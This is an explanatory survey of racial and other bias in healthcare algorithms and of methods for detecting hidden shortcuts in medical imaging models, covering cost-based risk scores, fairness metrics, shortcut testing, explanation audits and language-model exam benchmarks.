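Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools, with access to the inputs, scores and label that outsiders rarely get. The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black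 and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

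The cause was the label, the outcome the software was trained to predict. It used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next, and the health systems treated predicted cost as a measure of need. The score was fair as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year on average. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately therefore underestimates Black patients' need.

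The manufacturer chose cost deliberately, and much of the industry did the same. The manufacturer presumably did not intend the effect on Black patients, but it was foreseeable, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the United States spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs.

The team simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real score would probably change the share less, because it has to predict illnesses that the simulation took as given. The researchers also trained their own models. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model was trained to predict cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict the number of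 active chronic conditions. The illness model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

Doctors decided on most enrolments, so they could have corrected the score. The researchers compared the enrolled patients with those other rules would have chosen for the same number of places.

| Patients who get a place | Share who are Black |
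|---|---|
| Those actually enrolled | 19.2% |
| Random patients, in the same numbers from each score band | 18.3% |
| Those with the highest predicted costs | 17.2% |
| Those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each score band | 26.9% |
| Those with the most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

The doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Changing the label corrected much more of it, and *Biases in AI* cites a reported 84% reduction in racial bias after such a change to a commercial algorithm.

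Developers may be able to catch a bad label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents a method called AEquity and tests it on the same problem. The researchers labelled 1,024 patients, balanced by race, with total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions in turn. They report that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased label. Developers can use the method only to choose among labels that somebody has proposed, and they need a record of each patient's race.

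### Why deleting race does not remove it

The software in Obermeyer's study did not receive patients' race. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and object that the remaining data usually carry the same bias.

Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one lives near a specialist clinic and received $10,000 of care last year, while the other couldn't get time off work and received $8,200. A model trained to predict cost will rank the second patient lower even if race is not an input, and if more Black patients are in that position, their scores will be lower on average. Adding race to the inputs would not help, because the model would use it to predict costs more accurately. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) recommends examining how each variable is causally connected to the outcome,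 which would have led a developer to ask why some sick patients received so little care.

Deleting race from the hospital's records as well would make matters worse, since nobody could then have measured the gap.

### Race in an X-ray

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from such images. They treated race as a social and legal category, distinct from genetic ancestry. In external validation, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT, and 0.81 for mammograms.

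The researchers then tested whether patients' build, diagnoses or particular image features explained how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, diagnoses alone with at most 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and build with about 0.65. The networks still predicted race after the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, and when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. In most cases they did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, and they did better than chance on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. Nobody has found a part of the image that developers could remove to prevent these predictions, as they can crop out a metal marker.

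Other results are weaker. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound at several institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. The researchers attribute the networks' limited success with race to other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues mention a smaller chest X-ray study with an AUC of only 0.66, and think its training method may explain the low figure. Their own result is convincing for chest X-rays because it held up across three large collections, but it doesn't show that every kind of scan reveals race, and its cause remains unknown.

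### Predicting race is not the same as using it

A network trained to predict race is different from one trained to diagnose disease. Researchers therefore test what a diagnostic network encodes by replacing its final layer and training only the new layer to predict race, keeping the other weights fixed. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race this way and warned that diagnostic models might use race.

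*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows why training a new final layer to predict race can't settle whether a network uses race in its diagnoses. Suppose the network passes only two numbers, u and v, to its final layer, which calculates the disease score as u + v. A new final layer could predict race from u − v. A patient with u = 3 and v = 1 has the same disease score as one with u = 1 and v = 3, although their race scores are 2 and −2. The test would succeed, yet the diagnosis would not use race. If race also depended on u + v, the two predictions could not be separated.

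Researchers could test whether a model relied on ink beside a mole by changing only the ink. No one knows how to change only the race in an X-ray, so the evidence on whether models use race is indirect. Comparing error rates between groups is not enough to settle this, because the groups differ in other ways. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average 5 to 8 years younger than Asian and White patients, and 33% of their films showed fluid around the lung, compared with 41% for White patients. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test films to balance such differences, the gaps in error rates shrank but did not disappear.

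To test whether a network's diagnoses depend on sex, Achara and colleagues train a second network to make the same diagnosis from data balanced by sex and a third to predict sex. They then rank the regions of the image by their importance to each network. If the audited network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network's does, the audited network's diagnoses may depend on sex. This evidence is also correlational, but it comes from the diagnostic task itself.

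In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, combining four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex with race), six training methods, twelve settings and three random starts. Networks that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise a film with no findings, and 0.71 for race when the task was to detect fluid. Encoding an attribute is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but it does not prove that the model is unfair.

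### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

Calling a difference between groups a "gap" assumes that someone has decided what should be equal. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) sets out the usual definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the model to give positive results equally often in each group. Equalised odds, or equal error rates, requires it to find the same share of ill patients in each group and to raise false alarms for the same share of healthy ones. Equal opportunity requires only that it find the same share of ill patients in each group. Another standard, equal predictive value, requires a positive result to be right equally often in each group.

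Suppose a test finds 80% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones in each of two groups, but the disease is twice as common in one group.

| Per 1,000 patients (invented figures) | Group with 10% prevalence | Group with 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| False alarms | 90 of 900 | 80 of 800 |
| Positive results | 170 | 240 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 47% | 67% |

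The error rates are equal and the predictive values are far apart. Bayes' theorem shows that no adjustment can avoid this:

odds that a positive result is right = (sensitivity / false-alarm rate) × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence))

Equal error rates give both groups the same first factor, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.8/0.1 = 8. The second factor, the odds of having the condition before testing, is 1/9 in one group and 1/4 in the other. Multiplying the factors gives odds of 8/9 and 2, so a positive result is correct 47% of the time in the first group and 67% in the second. If error rates are equal, prevalence differs and the test detects any true cases, these percentages can match only if the test produces no false positives.

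The developers could raise the threshold for the group with less disease until 67% of its positive results were correct. But the model would then normally miss more of that group's ill patients, so the groups' error rates would no longer be equal. Demographic parity conflicts with both standards here because it would require the same number of positive results per 1,000 patients in each group, although one group has 100 more ill patients per 1,000.

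Real differences between groups can be as large. In the Boston X-rays, fluid around the lung appeared on 27% of films from White patients and 16% of those from Black patients. With the error rates above, 75% of a test's positive results would be correct for White patients and 60% for Black patients. Yang and colleagues found a related conflict in their trained networks. When the networks identified films with no findings, smaller gaps in error rates went with larger gaps in calibration for all four attributes. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the condition.

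The appropriate fairness measure depends on how clinicians use the result. If a clinician checks every positive, missed illnesses are a greater danger than false positives, so equal sensitivity across groups should come first. If a positive leads directly to a risky treatment, patients need to know that it is as likely to be correct for their group as for any other.

All of these measures except demographic parity rely on the recorded diagnosis. Suppose 200 people in a group are ill but doctors have diagnosed only 150. A model that finds 120 of the 150 and none of the others appears to have a sensitivity of 80%, although the true figure is 60%. Equalising error rates measured against such records could leave the group that doctors already underdiagnose with worse care.

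### Fairness at another hospital

In Yang's study, ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Group DRO and adversarial training, both described earlier, could close a gap with little loss in AUC at the hospital that supplied the training data.

The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate overall on the Boston collection also tended to be more accurate on the others, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller fairness gaps on the Boston collection tended to have larger gaps on the others, and in another 3 the correlation was positive but weak. The evidence on race comes from a single pair of collections, because only the Boston collection and CheXpert recorded it.

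The 2023 preprint of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, compares one network's performance in California with its performance after it was moved to Boston. The network's task was to recognise films with no findings, so a false positive meant declaring an ill patient healthy. In California, the false-positive rate was practically the same for women and men. In Boston, it was 3.9 percentage points higher than in California for women and 0.8 points higher for men.

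A developer who has no data from the new hospital still has to choose a network. Across 42 test settings, choosing the network that encoded the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. Adversarial training also did best on average. These averages are useful guidance, but they don't guarantee a fair result at any one hospital.

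The hospital should therefore repeat the check on its own patients. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that hospitals will often lack the expert labels to do so, especially in developing countries that import systems trained elsewhere. Without labels, a hospital can count how often each group gets a positive result but not how often those results are wrong.

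### When patients state their background

A language model may receive a patient's background in plain words, which makes it easier to test how the model uses that information. Kusner and Loftus suggest giving health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in the patient's name, with each name associated with a different ethnic group, and comparing the treatments they recommend. Developers can test a model in the same way by adding a sentence about race, income or country of birth to an otherwise identical message. The earlier experiments by Gourabathina and colleagues did this for gender.

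Some differences in the answers are justified. If a patient with abdominal pain says that she is a woman, a model should consider pregnancy. If a patient says that he has no insurance, it may reasonably suggest a cheaper clinic, but it should not rate his chest pain as less urgent. The team can list in advance which changes are medically justified, and clinicians can review the list. Kusner and Loftus also warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because a name or a sentence captures only a small part of what race means in a person's life. A model that gives the same advice to two matched profiles may still treat real patients differently if they describe their symptoms in different ways.

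### Removing the information

Some developers would remove information about race or sex from the model wherever they can, so that the model can't use it. Yang's results give this approach some support, since the networks that encoded the least about these attributes tended to stay fairest in new settings.

Removing information about race and sex is difficult in practice. Race seems to be spread throughout an X-ray, and even the better disentanglement methods left sex slightly readable. Removal also doesn't correct a biased label, as the cost score shows.

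The more basic objection is that the information may matter to patients' health. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex, which is a direct causal factor in breast cancer. They think a model should rely on such an attribute exactly as much as its true effect justifies. For race, they think the effect in their tasks is more likely to be indirect, for instance through income, and to vary with place and time. Removing information about race is then a reasonable default for a model that will be used in new settings, as long as this doesn't make it less accurate for any group.

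### Constraining the outcomes

Another approach is to limit how much results may differ between groups, a constraint of the sort Kearns and Roth propose. Dainow and Brey's requirement that different people get the same benefit has the same aim.

A model can satisfy a limit on differences between groups by getting worse. This is a more serious objection than the usual one, that someone has to choose among conflicting measures. Suppose a model finds 90% of ill patients in group A and 80% in group B. Developers could close the gap by lowering the figure for A to 80%, which would help nobody in B. Training under the constraint might also produce a model that finds only 75% in both. Yang and colleagues, citing earlier research, acknowledge that enforcing equality between groups can worsen performance for all of them.

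The charge is right about diagnosis, where finding fewer illnesses in one group frees no resources for another, but wrong about a programme with a fixed number of places. When the hospital in Obermeyer's study gives a place to a sicker Black patient instead of a healthier White one, the first patient gains the place that the second loses, and the question is who needs it more.

For diagnosis, developers can avoid the problem by aiming for the best result in the worst-off group instead of the smallest gap between groups. By that standard, 90% for group A and 80% for group B is better than 75% for both. Developers should still investigate the ten-point gap, because a gap often means that better data could help group B. Closing the gap doesn't have to make results much worse either. Many of Yang's corrected networks did so with little loss in overall AUC when tested on data from the same source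 as their training data.

### Keeping it where it helps the worse-off

Correlations with race can also help patients whom standard measures have failed. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays. Glocker and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce previously unexplained racial disparities in pain. The choice of label matters again, because a network trained to copy radiologists' grades can at best learn what radiologists look for, while one trained on patients' own reports may find sources of pain that the grades omit.

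Such a network doesn't need data on patients' race. But if the overlooked damage is more common among Black patients, the features that reveal it will be correlated with race. A developer who penalised all such features could delete the evidence that these patients' pain has a physical cause. Before removing a correlation, developers should find out which patients that would harm.

The objection to using race is that the medical profession has often defended it as beneficial and later regretted it. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that doctors disproportionately failed to diagnose lung disease in Black patients, and that a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 against considering race when interpreting lung tests. An adjustment for race that is accurate on average may still treat the effects of poverty or pollution as normal for that race.

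This is a stronger argument against entering race as an input than against keeping a physical feature correlated with it. Anyone who wants to keep either should show that it improves care for the worse-off group, and should look for a more direct measure. Reported pain is a better guide than race to who is in pain, and a patient's number of illnesses is a better guide than race or cost to who needs a nurse.

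### Who should decide

Some of these choices belong to developers, who can settle them before training without relying on a contested idea of justice. They can explain in writing why the label measures what patients need, record race and sex for testing even if the model does not receive them, and report error rates and predictive values for each group. They can also rule out any correction that makes one group worse off without helping another, and require a new check at each hospital.

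Gundersen and Bærøe argue that people who agree on the value of fairness still disagree about what it requires in particular cases, so a definition built into the software at a distance from patients can't be final. They want clinicians to help set the balance between false positives and false negatives. Clinicians know the consequences of each error, but patients bear them and may weigh a missed illness against an unnecessary biopsy differently from their doctors. Patients from the affected groups should therefore help choose the fairness measure and the threshold.

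Yang and colleagues would leave the decision about demographic variables to whoever deploys the model. A hospital that could save money through that decision is a poor judge of it on its own. The care-management programme existed partly to reduce costs, and a score that predicts costs serves that purpose well. Whether such a programme should serve the sickest patients or save the most money is a question about how to ration care. That question needs broad public debate even when the software is ordinary, although Gundersen and Bærøe reserve such debate for technology that transforms medical practice. Kusner and Loftus propose a rotating panel of affected people and experts from several fields, perhaps as part of a new international regulator.

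Such a panel could also conclude that a better score is not enough. A label based on illness would give more Black patients a nurse but would not remove the barriers that had kept their spending low.

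## Testing a trained model for correlations nobody has named

Some tests can expose a shortcut that nobody recorded, such as the chest drain, and a few can find correlations that developers have not suspected. Comparing error rates between recorded groups, such as men and women, cannot expose such a shortcut. Each test that can do so depends on someone knowing something about the shortcut or, failing that, about the patients, the hospitals or the disease.

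### Held-out patients and patients from elsewhere

Data from held-out patients contain the same correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on drains still scores well. A test set ten times larger would only make the misleading score more precise.

External validation can expose a model's reliance on a correlation that doesn't hold in new data. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a sepsis model from the US software company Epic. Hospitals used it based on the company's own validation, but it did much worse when outsiders tested it.

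Testing a model at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if that hospital differs from the old ones in whatever makes the shortcut work. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the invented drain model would again score about 97% at another hospital whose X-rays came mostly from treated patients. The number of outside hospitals is therefore a poor measure of how thorough validation was. For this model, one hospital that takes its X-rays before treatment would be a better test than five that take them afterwards.

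### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, describes a related problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The researchers trained the same network several times, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting values and the order of the examples. Networks that detected diabetic eye disease had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

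If two features predict the label equally well, the training loss does not favor either one, and the random seed may determine which the network relies on. A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, so a company that retrains with the same code and data has to test the new model.

Developers can also use this variation as a test. They train ten copies of the model, run them on X-rays from a new hospital, and count how often the copies disagree. They don't need to suspect a particular shortcut or have diagnoses from the new hospital. Frequent disagreement is a warning, but agreement is weak evidence of safety, because all ten copies may have learned to look for chest drains instead of signs of disease.

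### Changing one thing at a time

The experiments with ink beside moles and stray spaces in patients' messages were perturbation tests, in which researchers change one feature of the input and check whether the answer changes, so somebody has to think of the feature first.

The alteration must also be realistic. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) used a plain grey patch to cover the text that hospitals print in the corner of an X-ray. Attention to that corner increased in part of the network because the patch stood out. When they instead filled the area with texture copied from its surroundings, attention to the corner fell in 158 of 200 images.

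A tester who doesn't know which correlation to look for can cover each part of an image in turn and check whether the model's output changes. This can find a marker or a line of text, but not a feature spread across the image, such as whatever reveals a patient's race in a chest X-ray.

It may be easier to remove the evidence that should matter. If a network still detects pneumonia better than chance when the lungs are blacked out on the X-ray, it must be using information from somewhere else. The tester needs to know where the disease is, but not what the shortcut is. The result shows only that other information is available to the network, which might not use it when the lungs are visible. A blacked-out X-ray is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's predictions may be erratic.

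### Varying what the network knows about age

*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) varies how much information about age a network holds, because nobody can change only a patient's age in an X-ray. The researchers start with a network that detects fluid around the lung and add a second output that predicts age. During training, the error in predicted age also adjusts the part of the network that both outputs share. The researchers multiply this adjustment by a chosen factor, which makes the shared part hold more information about age if it is positive and less if it is negative.

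The team trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 factors. For each network, they measured how accurately a new final layer could predict age and how much diagnostic error rates changed with age. If networks with less information about age are consistently fairer, age is probably acting as a shortcut. They repeated the experiment after removing some of the training films to strengthen or weaken the link between age and disease.

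| Training films | Difference in mean age between patients with and without fluid | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Link removed | Close to zero | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age were fairer. The experiment also confirms that holding information about age differs from using it. The researchers compared networks from which age could be predicted with a similar average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained without the link and by 47% in networks trained with the strengthened link.

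The method also showed that networks used race as a shortcut when detecting enlarged hearts. A model for skin conditions was less likely to recognise acne in older patients, and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. But changing the amount of information about age made no significant difference to fairness, so Brown and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as a condition that looks different in different groups. They may have been right to, though the correlation was −0.18, not much weaker than the −0.22 they took as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-rays.

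Shortcut testing requires somebody to name an attribute and record it for every patient. Brown and colleagues add that the test shows whether a shortcut is present but not how large its effect is. In their simulations, the amount of information a network held about an attribute could vary widely with the random seed, so a tester who trained only a few networks could be misled.

### Locating a shortcut that people cannot see

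OSCAR, the method with which Achara and colleagues audit networks for reliance on sex, also needs a named attribute. It does not require anyone to know what the attribute looks like in an image. It compares how the audited network, a sex predictor and a network trained on balanced data rank the regions of an image. The audited network and the sex predictor may agree simply because both look at the lungs. The method allows for this with a partial correlation:

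ρ = (r_AS − r_AB r_SB) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_SB²))

Here r_AS is the correlation between the rankings of the audited network and the sex predictor, while r_AB and r_SB are their respective correlations with the balanced network's rankings. In a hypothetical case where r_AS is 0.8, r_AB is 0.6 and r_SB is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.72, so most of the agreement remains after allowing for what both share with the balanced network.

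To test the method, the researchers planted a link between sex and fluid around the lung in 10,000 training X-rays. All but 25 of the X-rays with fluid came from women, and all but 25 of those without it came from men. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and how the researchers divided the image. In a similar test with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, it was 0.89. On the X-rays, it fell towards zero as the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40%. In one type of network, a simple classifier could predict sex from the internal values almost equally well throughout, with an AUC of 0.92 at the start and 0.91 when the data were balanced. The partial correlation therefore detected a change that a test of stored information would have missed.

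The strongest planted link had exceptions in only 0.5% of films. With a weaker natural link, the partial correlation would be lower, and a developer would have to decide what value is cause for concern. The method also requires aligned images and depends on the quality of the importance maps. Achara and colleagues warn that it could miss a shortcut the network uses for only some patients.

### Searching for groups with many errors

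Developers can look for patients on whom a model fails without knowing in advance what those patients have in common. A program groups the test cases by the network's internal values and lists the groups with the most errors for a clinician to review. In CXR14, a radiologist comparing a high-error group with a low-error group might have noticed that drains were much rarer in the high-error group, without having thought of drains beforehand.

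The program can count errors only if each case has a correct diagnosis. The grouping must also put the relevant patients together, which was difficult for very small groups in Delzer and Bender's tests.

Small groups also produce false leads. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of patients of every kind, and a program divides 5,000 test patients into 500 groups of ten. By chance alone, about six groups will contain three or more errors. A group with a true error rate of 30% would be hard to distinguish from these. If the model was wrong about all ten patients of some kind, they would stand out, but only if the program had put them in the same group. Developers should therefore treat a group with many errors as a lead and test the model on new patients of the same kind.

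### How many patients a rare trigger requires

Suppose that one patient in 500 has some feature, such as an unusual implant, that may trigger a wrong answer. A test set of 5,000 patients will contain about ten of them, though anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. If the model gets all ten right, it may still have a high failure rate. When the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

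p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trigger cases, all answered correctly | Highest failure rate still compatible | Patients needed to find that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 150,000 |

A service that reads a million films a year would read films from about 2,000 patients with this implant. A model that failed on 26% of them would give about 520 wrong answers, yet it would have had a 5% chance of passing the test on ten cases.

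These figures apply only if somebody knows about the implant and can identify the patients who have it. If nobody has named the trigger, the developers see only the overall error rate. If one patient in 500 has the implant, a model that fails on all of them adds at most 0.2 percentage points to that rate. With 5,000 test patients and an error rate of 5%, chance alone moves the measured rate by up to about 0.6 points in either direction, so the developers could not tell from it whether the model fails on every patient with the implant or on none.

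Once somebody suspects the implant, the team no longer needs 150,000 patients, because it can ask hospitals for 300 X-rays that show one. A clinician's hunch or a report of a single strange error is therefore very valuable to the people testing the model.

The calculation is too optimistic if the cases are not independent. Ten X-rays with the implant might come from only two patients. If the model treats all of a patient's X-rays alike, the test in effect has two cases, and finding no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of 78%. Reinke and colleagues found in experiments on surgical videos that ignoring this kind of grouping can understate uncertainty.

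### Whether explanations reveal an unknown signal

If average scores cannot reveal a rare trigger, developers might look for it in explanations of the model's predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted the signals, so they knew which models were faulty. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of arthritic knees, and X-rays of hands from which a network estimated a child's stage of bone development. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to some training images of one class.

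They then checked that the models had learned the signal. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the chosen class, then measured the share that the model now assigned to that class. They called a model "spurious" if this share was above 85% and "normal" if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

The team tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces a heatmap, and the team compared four ways of calculating it. Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with example images, such as the wrist or a hospital tag. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

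The researchers measured the visual similarity of heatmaps on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| What the researchers compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's heatmap on images with the signal, and a map marking only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 | The heatmap points to the signal |
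| Spurious and normal models' heatmaps, images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 | Nothing looks wrong |
| Spurious and normal models' heatmaps, images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 | A sound model looks faulty |

Users could see from the heatmaps that the spurious model responded to the tag if they examined an image containing it, but they had little chance of discovering this from images without the tag. The heatmaps did not show the blur even on images that contained it. Three of the four methods produced rather different heatmaps for the two models on images without the tag, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer normally has no sound version of the model for comparison, and an unusual heatmap doesn't identify a tag that isn't in the image.

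The heatmaps also raised false alarms. When a tag was present, the heatmaps of normal models tended to highlight it even though the models did not depend on it. A developer who trusted the heatmaps might discard a sound model.

Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it detected the blur less well. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones. The researchers also tried a program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Training point ranking could reveal a signal, but only to a user who chose a test image containing it and noticed that the top-ranked training images shared it.

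The team then tested whether people could use the explanations. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

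| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. Heatmaps and concept scores raised some doubt, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, but a rating in the middle of the scale would probably not stop a release. Training point ranking made people equally hesitant about both models. The spurious model's median rating fell below 3 only among participants who had been warned and saw concept scores.

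These results are a strong reason not to rely on heatmap reviews to find unknown shortcuts. They are weaker evidence about doctors, because the participants judged dog breeds and many had little experience with machine learning. A radiologist might find a highlighted hospital tag more suspicious than a layperson would.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) criticises the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used because they are hard to interpret and cannot be compared across kinds of explanation. Using a measure based on information theory, it finds that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's dependence on a planted signal, but in forms that people often cannot perceive. This result supports building programs to read explanations, and it agrees with the blinded experiment's finding that showing explanations to people is often not enough.

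### Generated images and the eyes of dermatologists

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influence a model's answer, but not which features in those parts matter. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used a more informative method to study five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless spots that resemble them. As in DeGrave's earlier study of COVID-19 chest X-rays, an image generator altered each picture until the classifier's answer changed. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms.

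Nobody had to guess beforehand which correlations the classifiers had learned. If the generator could change a classifier's output from "benign" to "melanoma" by altering the skin around the mole, the dermatologists could see the change and name it. They found that the classifiers used some of the same evidence as doctors, such as patterns of pigment within the mole, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, quotes Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist on the team, about a classifier that associated hairiness with melanoma. She considers the association incorrect and says such findings would let developers fix the problem.

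Other groups have applied similar methods to other images. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes training a generator around a finished classifier without changing the classifier. The team applied this method to classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that predicts race. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* presents a newer type of generator for retinal images. It can add signs of disease to a healthy retina while preserving the blood vessels that identify the patient, and experts judged the results realistic. Realism matters because a classifier might respond to a flaw in the generated image that no camera would produce.

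The generator can draw only what it has learned from its training images. If an implant appears in one image in 500, the generator may never add or remove it. Dermatologists can name only the changes they notice, so they might miss a faint pattern across the whole image. An alteration often changes several features at once. If the skin becomes rougher and redder, the team needs a separate perturbation test to find out which change affected the model's answer.

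Doctors may also dismiss a valid signal that medicine has overlooked, as it once overlooked the tissue around breast tumours. An audit of real classifiers can't show how many shortcuts it missed, because nobody has a complete list of them. An experiment could measure the number missed by planting signals, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and showing generated images to doctors who don't know about the planted signals.

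### Looking for the responsible component

Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for the part of a vision transformer that carries out a shortcut. This network divides an image into 196 small squares, and its 144 attention heads determine how much information it takes from each square. One head put up to 35% of its attention on a single square, compared with 12% for the next-highest head.

The researchers ran the network on 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. In 62% of them, the head's attention to the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, was more than twice its attention to the central area containing the lungs. The same was true of 79% of 200 X-rays from CXR14. When the researchers replaced the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% in the affected images and stayed about the same in the others. The text therefore seems to attract this head's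 attention.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched the head off in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.34). When they switched off two more heads, the diagnosis changed in 9.8% and 11.7% (p = 0.53). They conclude that the network's reliance on text is spread across many components, so that tests of its answers can't detect the problem.

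The diagnosis may not depend on what this head detects, a simpler explanation that fits the results at least as well. The researchers first identified the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, before the network was trained on any X-rays, so its response to high-contrast corners can't be a correlation learned from hospital data. Further training on X-rays hardly changed the head's behaviour, which the researchers take as a sign that the text helped with the diagnosis. But training might also leave a head unchanged because it has little effect on the answer.

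A simple perturbation test could decide between these explanations by removing the text from the image and recording whether the diagnosis changes. Muhumuza and Kalenzi recorded only the change in attention. A search for unusual heads can still find possible problems with little effort, and it needs no diagnoses or list of shortcuts. Anyone who finds a suspicious head should test the model's answers before calling the model unsafe.

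### Exam questions with the evidence removed

Developers often test medical language models on multiple-choice exams. A model may choose the right option by working out the answer, or by recognising a familiar question or a typical pairing of symptoms and disease. Bedi and colleagues tried to separate these in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now right. Accuracy fell for all six models, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and by about 38 points for Llama 3.3.
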